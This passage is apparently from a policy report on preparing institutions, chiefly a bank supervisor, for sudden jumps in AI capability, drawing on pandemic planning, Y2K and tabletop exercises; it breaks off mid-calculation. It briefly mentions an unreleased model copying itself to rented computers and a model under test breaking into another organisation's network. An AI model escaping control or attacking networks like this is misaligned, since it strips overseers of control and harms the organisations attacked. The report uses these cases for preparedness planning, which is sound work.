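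RAND uses exercises to find out what such plans should contain. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series called "Day After AGI". Each exercise presents participants with an event that is both an immediate national crisis and a signpost toward a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and foreign partners.

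When GPT-4o was a current model, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, noted on his blog One Useful Thing that many organisations plan ten years ahead but few allow for AI getting better. He asked ordinary organisations to consider four futures instead of a single official one: AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially, or reaches AGI.

Mollick thinks organisations avoid such planning partly because public debate is about superintelligence, which seems either absurd or impossible to plan for. He also found that few people in his audiences had spent the roughly ten hours needed to learn what current systems could do. Many others respond to each new ability by pointing to something AI still does badly. He recommends scenario planning, in which an organisation works out how its strategy might have to change in each of several possible futures. People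 usually need a long time to learn to do this well, so he suggested letting GPT-4o do most of the planning.

An organisation that planned only for the first of Mollick's four futures in 2024 would have been badly wrong by late 2026, while one that considered all four would at least have had something to consult. But the futures differ only in how capable AI becomes. A bank also needs to know who has the AI and whether attackers get it first, so a plan covering all four could still miss the bank's most serious problem.

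Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly proposes that public bodies write rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Officials would revise the rules on a fixed cycle, perhaps every three or six months. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal, but regular review should help because people often write plans once and then forget about them.

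### What if planners imagine the wrong futures?

Planners will get many details wrong, but they can still benefit if different crises call for the same response. A bank supervisor that prepares for an escaped AI and then faces a criminal gang will still need to isolate a bank, restore its records and reach its managers at night. Working through an imaginary crisis can also reveal a missing legal power. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone could order the computers' owners to shut it down.

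Having many scenarios doesn't help if they all share the same mistake. Lizka argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that people often imagine advanced AI arriving in a world that earlier AI has barely changed. If earlier systems have already transformed governments or research, preparation based on today's world could be nearly worthless. People might then wish they had prepared to use enormous political will, or to manage without a competent government.

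Mengesha and colleagues are partly open to this objection. One of their axes is whether AI has begun to improve itself, but they apply it only to loss of control. They don't vary how far earlier AI has changed the government or the firms it is trying to protect, and in the deployable gate they assume a competent government throughout. They do recommend revising the scenarios at agreed signposts, which would help if institutions followed through. But they note that the FEMA scenarios continued to shape American plans long after the threats had changed.

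Planners could add an axis for the extent to which earlier AI has changed the world. But another binary axis would double the number of combinations from 32 to 64, and the team didn't have time to finish rating the original 32. Testing only the highest-ranked measures against a changed world would take less work.

The bank supervisor, for example, might assume that AI agents already run most overnight payments. Restoring records from protected copies would probably still work. An emergency call between bank managers might be too slow, because the agents could move a lot of money before everyone had joined. The order to isolate a bank would also have to reach its agents, so the supervisor should find out now whether the bank's night staff know how to stop the agents.

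## Have plans and exercises worked in past emergencies?

COVID-19 is the best-documented test of advance planning, because governments had written plans, researchers had scored countries on their preparedness, and both could later compare the plans with the death tolls. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, but a few months later the government almost entirely abandoned its only pandemic strategy.

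### A plan for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials assumed that half the population might fall ill and 2.5% of those might die, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. They also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so they planned to cope with the deaths rather than prevent them. They gave little thought to lockdowns, and the Treasury had no plan for an economy in which everyone stayed at home.

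Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a worse error than planning for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for well over a year before the pandemic.

Officials believed that a flu plan would also work for other respiratory diseases, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". A separate health service programme already used testing, contact tracing and isolation against very dangerous diseases, but only for small numbers of patients. Its new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Neither the flu plan nor this programme was suited to COVID-19, and Hallett received no adequate explanation of why nobody had closed the gap.

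Christopher Wormald, the most senior official in the health department, told the inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period". He now prefers flexible capabilities that officials can combine to suit the disease. Hallett wants these too, but she also wants a strategy that sets out several kinds of outbreak and the benefits and drawbacks of each response. She seems right to ask for both. Laboratories that can expand quickly are useful in many outbreaks, but ministers also need a way to judge whether a lockdown would do more good than harm.

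The pandemic resembled a jump in AI capability in that a familiar kind of danger arrived in an unfamiliar form and grew quickly. A bank supervisor who had planned only for stolen passwords could be caught unprepared in the same way. But criminals, unlike a virus, can study a bank's defences and attack whatever the planners left out.

### What Exercise Cygnus revealed

The UK government had learned of weaknesses in its pandemic preparedness from Exercise Cygnus in October 2016. More than 950 people from national and local bodies took part in the three-day exercise, which began in the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic and included four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. The organisers concluded that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They also listed 22 detailed lessons, which covered problems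 such as a shortage of spare capacity in hospitals and social care.

Ministers discussed pandemic flu four months later and had officials set up a board to improve readiness, but their own committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented. Hallett does not think Yellowhammer fully explains the delay, because the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

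Cygnus itself was also flawed. It started in week seven, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. Only 8 of 42 local emergency forums took part, and the Local Government Association didn't obtain the report until after another body went to court in 2020.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had come closer to what happened. Officials imagined an outbreak in England of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is also caused by a coronavirus. In their scenario, three patients became 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a plan to scale up testing. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing.

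The exercises therefore partly worked, since they found serious weaknesses years in advance, but the follow-up failed. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan that names who will do what. A supervisor could go further and refuse to run an exercise until it has set aside staff to act on the results.

### Did better-prepared countries lose fewer people?

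Researchers have also compared preparedness across countries. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first in that edition but fared badly in the COVID-19 pandemic.

The relationship between index scores and COVID-19 death rates depended on when researchers collected the data. In the larger EU countries and the UK, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores at first went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 20 studies, of which 12 looked at mortality. Seven of the 12 linked higher scores to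 more deaths and three linked them to fewer, with one study reporting both at different stages.

Better-prepared countries appeared to do worse against COVID-19 partly because they recorded their deaths from it more completely, according to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They also tend to be richer and have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for dying of the disease.

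Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for these problems in 183 countries. They started from *excess deaths*, the deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted for age:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate.

Suppose two countries each had 20,000 excess deaths. At US rates, the country with the older population would have lost 40,000 people and the younger one 10,000. Their ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the older country did much better.

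After this adjustment, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Allowing for income, each five extra points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The result was nearly the same with the 2019 scores, which, unlike later ones, could not reflect what countries did during the pandemic. But the link disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

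Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found the same link across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant within either group. They suspect the index mostly measures how rich and well run a country is. That is plausible, but splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest benefit harder to detect.

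The detailed scores support the same conclusion. In the data from Ledesma and colleagues, effective government was among the factors most strongly linked to lower mortality. Emergency planning had a small link, only just distinguishable from chance. The estimate for exercising response plans was too uncertain to tell a useful benefit from none. The index also leaves out political leadership, which Prasiska and colleagues think partly explains the poor American result.

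So general capacity probably saved lives, but these studies can't show how much plans contributed. Rankings of countries or banks by AI readiness will probably have the same problem, because those with the best planning documents will often also have the most money and staff.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea is the usual example of a country that learned from an earlier emergency. In 2015, a single imported case of MERS led to 186 infections and 36 deaths, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, though other accounts give 38 deaths. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* notes that the country's disease control agency had already set up a division for public health crises in 2007. But *Infectious disease-related laws* records that MERS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases when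 the first patients fell ill, and that auditors later found officials had started their investigation late and ended it too early.

Some of the changes made afterwards were written into law. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* lists new rules on publishing patients' movements, compelling people to take tests, designating isolation facilities and giving isolated people paid leave. Other changes allowed firms to develop test kits quickly. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 test on 7 February 2020, according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, and the country could soon test more than 20,000 people a day.

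Living through MERS prepared South Korea in ways that legislation could not. People had painful memories of the disease, which probably made them more willing to follow health advice, and officials had learned how much damage one undiagnosed patient could do in a hospital. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* reports that the health ministry's own review credited tracing, isolation and quarantine with ending the outbreak, without a new drug or vaccine. Staff had practised these methods on a real disease, and they used them again in 2018 when another traveller brought MERS into the country. *The Korean 3T Practice* counts the 2018 response as a successful defence.

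The effects of South Korea's MERS outbreak and of its laws cannot be cleanly separated, because the outbreak is why parliament passed the laws. The British case shows that knowing about another country's experience is not enough, since the officials in Exercise Alice asked the right question about South Korea but did not follow it up. A painful outbreak is not strictly necessary for a good response either. New Zealand had one of the lowest mortality ratios in the study by Ledesma and colleagues without a MERS outbreak like South Korea's, though an island can close its borders more easily.

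Many experts thought South Korea's preparations were insufficient even after 2015, because the government had not built the specialised hospitals they wanted.

The lessons carried over partly because the second emergency resembled the first. Both diseases were respiratory and caused by coronaviruses, and isolating infected people worked against both. An institution that has dealt with an attack by one AI model would similarly benefit from that experience if the next model did the same thing faster. The experience would help less against a model that attacked in a new way, and it might create false confidence, as the mild flu pandemic of 2009 did in Britain.

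### The year-2000 problem

People preparing for the year 2000 had the advantage over pandemic planners of knowing the date. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years repairing them, and common estimates put the worldwide cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The date passed with few serious failures.

It is surprisingly hard to prove that the repairs were responsible:

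benefit of repairs = damage without repairs − damage with repairs.

Little damage occurred after the Y2K repairs, but nobody saw how much there would have been without them. The quiet New Year could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger had been slight all along.

In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin questioned the value of the repairs, noting that some countries and small firms did little and also had few problems. Defenders reply that many of these relied less on computers and could use repairs that suppliers had already made for more careful customers. Some of the faults were real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date change, and more than 150 women got wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. But we can't infer from one such case how many others the repairs prevented.

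Engineers had better evidence about individual systems because they could set the clock forward on a copy and see whether it failed. A bank supervisor can do something similar by running the same AI attack against repaired and unrepaired copies of banking software. This would show how well the repair works against that attack, but not how often criminals would have tried it.

The year 2000 repair work closely resembles what banks face after a jump in AI hacking ability, since thousands of organisations had to fix old software that they shared. But the timing is a poor comparison, because everyone had years of warning and competition could not bring the deadline forward.

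### Fantasy documents and useful planning

The American sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some plans are "fantasy documents", which reassure people more than they guide anyone. An organisation may write one when it has little experience of a disaster and no real means of controlling it, but still needs to convince the public that it can cope. It then treats the unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Clarke's examples include plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and for recovering from nuclear war. Such plans can do harm, because people may accept a danger that they would otherwise have questioned.

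"Ready for flu, ready for anything" sounds partly like reassurance, and Hancock said in evidence that he found it "reassuring" to hear of the board set up after Cygnus. But Britain had dealt with flu pandemics before and officials expected to use the strategy, so it was not purely for show. An instruction is there for reassurance when nobody can say who would carry it out if the crisis began tonight. A supervisor can check its own plan by asking that question about each instruction.

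The usual reply to Clarke is that planning has value even when the plan fails, or, as Dwight Eisenhower liked to say, that plans are worthless but planning is everything. For example, New York lost its emergency operations centre and the equipment in it on 11 September 2001, because the centre was in a building at the World Trade Center. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, in *Elements of Resilience after the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), describe how the city rebuilt it within days on a pier where staff had been due to hold a bioterrorism exercise. The staff still knew one another and knew what a centre had to do.

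Operation Yellowhammer offers weaker support. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the UK inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to other work. Officials had also learned about supply chains and stockpiled medicines. Dowden had a reason to judge the operation kindly, because he had served in the department that ran much of it. The operation also took people away from preparing for a pandemic, and the work this stopped has to be weighed against its benefits.

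Planning for the wrong emergency can therefore still help, but that doesn't justify a bad plan. Staff at banks and regulators would get to know one another just as well while planning for a likely attack.

### Do tabletop exercises improve later performance?

In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do. Reviews give this practice modest support. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) found evidence that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence and expose gaps in plans, but much less evidence about whether organisations then performed better in real emergencies. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed disaster training for hospital staff and found too little rigorous research to draw firm conclusions.

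Confidence is a doubtful measure of whether an exercise worked, since a badly designed one can raise it too. Performance in real emergencies is hard to compare because emergencies are rare and organisations that run many exercises tend to be better funded. A fairer test would give a tabletop exercise to 20 of 40 similar banks, chosen at random, and surprise all 40 with the same drill six months later. Researchers could then compare how long each group took to isolate a damaged system. Until somebody does this, the best reason to hold an exercise is that it can reveal a missing phone number or legal power at little expense.

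### Exercises about AI

Exercises on AI range from ordinary security incidents to the arrival of systems far more capable than today's. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two exercises on security incidents in 2024 with AI developers and other companies, and used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily share about an AI security incident and what the agency will do with it. It is useful, but it deals mainly with coordination during familiar kinds of incidents, not with a sudden jump in AI capability.

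RAND's 2025 "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to simulating a sudden jump in AI capability. In one, "Robot Insurgency", players acting as senior US officials faced a destructive cyber attack without knowing who or what was behind it. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign government or an AI that nobody controlled. This finding is useful because officials can work on ways to identify an attack's source before they need them.

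*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players represent governments and technology companies, and choose policies and research as AI improves. The facilitators saw races between players make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and the security of AI developers' systems repeatedly mattered.

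Games like these can show players a problem they had overlooked, but not how often it would occur in reality, because the designers decide what the AI can do and the players know that nobody will be hurt. Britain's experience with Cygnus, which began in week seven, also suggests that players will learn nothing about preventing an AI's escape if the game starts after the AI has escaped.

### A stress test of university policies

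Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, ran an exercise using documents instead of players. Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and wrote 15 scenarios, covering five areas of university life at three levels of AI autonomy. At the first level, AI assists a person who stays in control. At the second, a person delegates a bounded task to it. At the third, it acts with standing authority and little supervision. For example, an AI might help a student follow a lecture, attend a class in the student's place, or represent the student in an appeal. Poudyal fixed the documents and scenarios on 20 July 2026, before judging any case.

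Poudyal checked whether five universities' documents led to an accountable decision in each of 15 scenarios, for a total of 75 cases. The decision could come from a fixed rule or a named person's judgment, provided that the person had criteria, a procedure and a route for review. A strong statement of principle could not make up for the lack of a decision-maker.

| Level of AI autonomy | Cases with a clear route to a decision |
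|---|---|
| AI assists a person | 16 of 25 |
| A person delegates a task | 4 of 25 |
| AI acts with standing authority | 0 of 25 |

The universities did best on student assessment, where they already had rules about who had written a piece of work. All four successes at the second level were there. The universities did worst when AI represented a person, and none of the 15 cases had a clear route.

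The documents never directly contradicted one another, and in every case they named at least some responsible role. But in 50 cases they did not give the person in that role adequate criteria or a procedure for deciding. A university could therefore have an AI policy and an AI committee but still have no way to decide whether a student's AI may speak at an appeal. Poudyal recommends supplying these criteria and procedures rather than writing more principles.

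The test resembles a capability jump more closely than the other cases do, because the activity stays recognisable while the AI takes on more of it. The match is still imperfect, since a university can often refuse to give an AI standing authority, but a bank cannot choose whether an AI attacks it. The strict scoring also counts a case as unresolved even if sensible staff would have settled it in an afternoon. One person did all the coding, and the universities may have unpublished internal procedures. Poudyal suggests that universities repeat the test after changing their rules, which would show whether their written rules can handle a higher level of autonomy. Testing whether the universities can handle it in practice would require giving staff a case and watching what they do.

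## When is it safe to respond to jumps as they occur?

The British government abandoned almost all of its pandemic strategy within months of needing it, so an official might fairly ask whether the strategy was worth writing. Perhaps a bank supervisor should likewise wait until it can see what a new AI model does, and then spend its limited money on a response that fits. There are good arguments for waiting, several of them from people who want institutions to prepare.

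### The value of deciding later

Economists worked out the central argument in 1974, in papers about irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry independently studied the same kind of problem. Building now rules out preserving the area, even if the planner learns next year that preservation would have been better. The economists showed that keeping the choice open until more is known therefore has a value of its own, a form of *option value*, even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

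Suppose a group of banks can spend £40 million on a defence against one type of AI attack and can't get the money back. There is an even chance that attackers will use that type, in which case the defence saves £100 million. Otherwise it saves nothing. If the banks buy now, they can expect to gain

½ × £100m − £40m = £10m.

If they wait a year, find out which attack is coming and buy only if they need the defence, they can expect

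½ × (£100m − £40m) = £30m.

The option to wait is worth £20 million. It is worth less if attacks begin during the year, and if waiting would lose more than £40 million of the £100 million, the banks should buy now.

Option value is an argument against commitments that are hard to reverse. A supervisor that spends a week testing a model commits itself to almost nothing, so the argument gives it no reason to postpone the test. The argument can also favour caution by AI developers. Arrow and Fisher worried about planners who build too soon, and a company that publishes a model's weights is in a similar position because it can't take them back.

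Restrictions on AI can be hard to reverse too. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, object that precautionary rules limit people's freedom before anyone has shown that the harm will occur. They add that these rules burden the companies that build a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it. Like Toner, they expect controls on a dangerous ability to become more intrusive as the ability spreads. They think enforcing those controls would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones.

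### Working on the wrong problem

Early work can also be wasted because people misjudge what they will need. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or how best to prevent it. Somebody might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

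Lawmakers have the same difficulty. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that Europe's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, faces enforcement delays and needs updating to match newer systems. Europe may still have been right not to wait, because amending a law may be quicker than writing one from scratch.

Ord thought people should start early on work that improves their own abilities, brings in more people, or shows whether they are heading in the right direction. He thought the same, less confidently, about work that has to happen in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. By this reasoning, the bank supervisor would put off a detailed rule about one type of attack but start hiring and training the staff who will eventually write it.

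His advice also depended on how much time seemed to be left. In 2014 he cited a survey of experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, about 25 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), his own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, twelve years away, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. The milestones differ slightly, but there is clearly less time left for the postponed work.

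Ord now warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to last until the events happen, when it will be too late for all but "the most knee-jerk responses". A minister who hears that the experts disagree may pick the date that suits the ministry. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't.

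### Better tools next year

A supervisor that waits may also have stronger AI to help it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) accept this argument for waiting for some kinds of work. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a scientist who searches for drugs by hand today can make a difference only until that AI arrives.

Bank repairs may be similar. Suppose they take nine months with today's tools, and that in six months a new tool will make the work three times as fast. Banks that wait for the tool finish in month nine. Banks that start now and switch to the tool when it arrives have what would have been three months of work left. With the tool it takes one month, so they finish in month seven. Waiting would save a bank four months of work but leave it unprotected for two more months. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on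 how soon the attacks come.

It also depends on whether the banks can use the tool. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the most powerful publicly available models because of procurement and confidentiality rules, and that some officials may not trust the advice. An institution counting on help from future AI should therefore remove these obstacles now. Otherwise the criminals will have the new model on the day of its release, while the supervisor is still waiting for permission.

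### Political will comes in bursts

Even a well-designed reform may get nowhere in a quiet year, yet legislators may adopt it within weeks of a disaster. Political scientists call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, in which policy hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. Watney gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to the PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security. Most of America's modern defences against biological attack date from the short period after the anthrax letters of the same year.

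Governments can also set up new bodies quickly. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* argues that they could move as fast on AI as they did when they created the International Energy Agency, soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s began. But the first oil shock had already done its damage by then. An institution founded after a crisis helps with the next one, so waiting for a crisis is acceptable only if the first is survivable. Quick agreements also may not last. The article's other main example, a global minimum tax on companies, broke down when the United States withdrew.

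Nobody can schedule a burst of political will, and it may not last long. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says that the alarm over AI in September 2026 began when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, and that there was nothing new in his warnings. Before the month was over, the Hindustan Times opinion column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* judged that the panic was already passing.

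Public concern doesn't guarantee legislation either. After the American elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. He still expected Congress to find it hard to pass a strong AI law. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. He thought narrower measures had a better chance, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft. A supervisor that needs a new legal power could wait for a disaster and then find that too few members of Congress will vote for it.

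### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

New abilities often take years to affect the economy, because somebody has to turn them into products, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve the result. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal despite their enormous effects. If AI follows the same pattern, a jump in a laboratory would reach the job market gradually enough for governments to see it coming.

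The American economy has fit this account so far. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts their view of jobs. Growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said the framework is correct unless a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He takes this possibility seriously, but doesn't believe any milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

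A labour ministry could reasonably rely on this argument to delay paying for a huge retraining programme. A bank supervisor can't rely on it, because Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. Banks do have to change how they work before they can use AI to repair their software, so slow adoption can leave them further behind the attackers.

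For dangers of this kind, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in resilience. They think restricting access to a dangerous ability can give governments a few months at most, which should be used to prepare. They expect policymakers who neglect resilience to end up forced into more onerous and less effective measures. People who cite the slow-adoption argument as a reason to do nothing about hacking are therefore misusing it.

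Recursive self-improvement would also be hard for outsiders to observe, since it would happen inside an AI developer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) suggests that recursive self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control of AI. A ministry that relies on slow adoption needs a way to find out when it has begun.

### The timing condition

Waiting is safe only if the warning time covers both the decision and the lead time. A labour ministry may have years of warning and need only months to act, so it can often wait where the bank supervisor can't.

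A slow measure also meets a stronger model than the one that prompted it. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, it grows in twelve months by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8.

If a measure takes nine months to put in place, the ability it addresses will be almost five times as large by then. The danger may grow by more or less than the ability does, but defences that a supervisor designs for the current model will be wrong for the model that exists when they are ready.

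Warning time can also be much shorter than it looks. The Hindustan Times column notes that since April 2026 the leading laboratories have said they hold back research models as too dangerous to release. A bank's warning time can't start until somebody outside the developer hears of such a model. When a model under test broke into another organisation's network in July, that organisation had no warning, because the attack was the first sign of the new ability.

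The United Nations' scientific panel on AI raised the same problem in its preliminary 2026 report. According to The Indian Express, the panel warned that governments that wait for complete scientific certainty may act only after serious harm has occurred. The delay would be worst if the harm is irreversible, as when thieves publish stolen customer records.

### Preparations that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which preparations can wait until very capable AI can help with them. They expect that AI able to do the work of human researchers will compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They would leave some problems for later, such as most work on nanotechnology, though they want at least a few people to develop expertise in it. They also list several conditions under which waiting is a mistake. The last column of the table below applies these conditions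 to the bank supervisor.

| Why the work can't wait | An example from MacAskill and Moorhouse | A version for banks |
|---|---|---|
| The problem arrives before the AI that could solve it | People use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country | Models can attack old banking software before any model can repair it safely |
| The opportunity closes early | Countries are now settling norms on autonomous weapons | Banks are about to sign ten-year contracts with software suppliers |
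| The work takes years | Governments negotiate treaties and officials learn a new subject | The supervisor trains examiners who understand AI |
| People will agree only while they don't know who will benefit | The United States and China promise to share power after a race to build superintelligence | Banks agree to share the cost of rescuing whichever of them criminals attack |

The first of these conditions shows why the prospect of better tools isn't always enough. If a small group used AI to take over a government, it would also control any stronger AI developed later, even if that AI could in principle restore the balance of power.

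An institution that waits for a technology to mature may find that others have already written the rules, and those rules can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and observe that the last significant one stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

The least familiar argument is about ignorance of who will win. Suppose two countries are in a race, and the winner will control all the resources. A country with a 20% chance of winning can expect 20% of the resources on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would rather have a guaranteed 20%, since the first share of a vast fortune is worth far more to it than the last. Both countries could therefore gain from a promise to share if they make it before the race is decided, but once one has won, it no longer has a reason to make that promise.

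It would also have little reason to keep one. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a commitment credible would be very challenging. The banks can commit more easily, because a court can enforce a contract between them. They still have to sign it before an attack, since a bank that has escaped one has less to gain by paying for the other banks.

Someone who rejects the forecast of a century's progress in a decade can still accept most of this table. Examiners take years to train and contracts come up for renewal however fast AI advances.

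### Rules made in a panic

An institution that waits will often have to decide under pressure. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events had moved ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

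Haste also affects which laws get passed. Watney predicts that if no one has prepared good proposals when a political window opens, legislators will choose among panic, symbolic laws, rules drafted by industry, and badly aimed overreactions. This weakens the argument from punctuated equilibrium, because people can draft proposals before a shock even if the political will to pass them comes only afterward.

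American policy in 2026 had some of these faults. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* says nobody had made clear which agency would judge whether AI companies were keeping their commitments, or what would count as breaking them. The administration had also imposed export controls on a leading developer with little justification, and had no duty to publish its reasons. Cato is a libertarian think tank that distrusts most regulation, and it doesn't attribute these gaps to haste alone. But officials can name an agency and define a breach before a jump occurs, without knowing anything about the next model.

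### A worked decision

A simple example with invented numbers combines the arguments on both sides. Suppose a bank supervisor faces two equally likely futures. In one, attackers target the banks' old software, and in the other, they take over the AI agents that make the banks' payments. The supervisor has one response for each future. A response that matches the future prevents 100 units of loss, and a mismatched one prevents 20. Either response costs 10 units.

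If the supervisor picks a response now, it has an even chance of being right:

½ × 100 + ½ × 20 − 10 = 50.

If it waits, it learns which future holds and chooses the right response, but it may be too late. Let q be the chance that it is in time, and suppose a late response saves nothing. Waiting is then worth

100q − 10.

Waiting is better than acting now only if the supervisor is more than 60% sure of responding in time. If it is less sure, it should act now, even though it has an even chance of choosing the wrong response.

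The timing condition determines q. Suppose the warning time is equally likely to be anything from zero to 15 months and the response takes nine months, including the decision. The supervisor is in time if it gets at least nine months of warning, so q = (15 − 9) ÷ 15 = 0.4. Waiting is then worth 30, compared with 50 for acting now.

The supervisor could also spend 15 on standing staff who keep the contracts, contacts and legal orders ready for both responses. If they cut the response from nine months to three, q rises to 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8, and waiting is worth

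100 × 0.8 − 10 − 15 = 55.

Waiting becomes the best choice, but only because the supervisor has paid to be able to wait.

That result is fragile. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Act now | Wait unprepared | Wait with standing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| A mismatched response saves 60 instead of 20 | 70 | 30 | 55 |
| A late response still saves 30 | 50 | 48 | 61 |
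| The warning points to the wrong future one time in five | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| There is only a one-in-four chance of either attack | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Acting now is much more attractive if the supervisor can find a measure that works fairly well in both futures, because the supervisor then has less to learn by waiting. Acting now is also the best option if the warning is unreliable. Early testing could make a large difference, since it can show the supervisor what kind of attack to expect as well as when.

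The last row of the table gives the strongest case for ordinary waiting. A supervisor that acts now spends 10 whether or not anybody attacks, and one with standing staff spends 15. A supervisor that waits unprepared spends nothing unless there is an emergency, and with these numbers it does better than one that acts now whenever the chance of an attack is below one in three. Real staff would have other work to do in quiet years, so they would cost less than the table shows.

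The example also assumes that the supervisor gets only one response. Suppose that it can act now and then, if it guessed wrong, pay another 10 for the right response when the warning comes. Even without standing staff, this is worth

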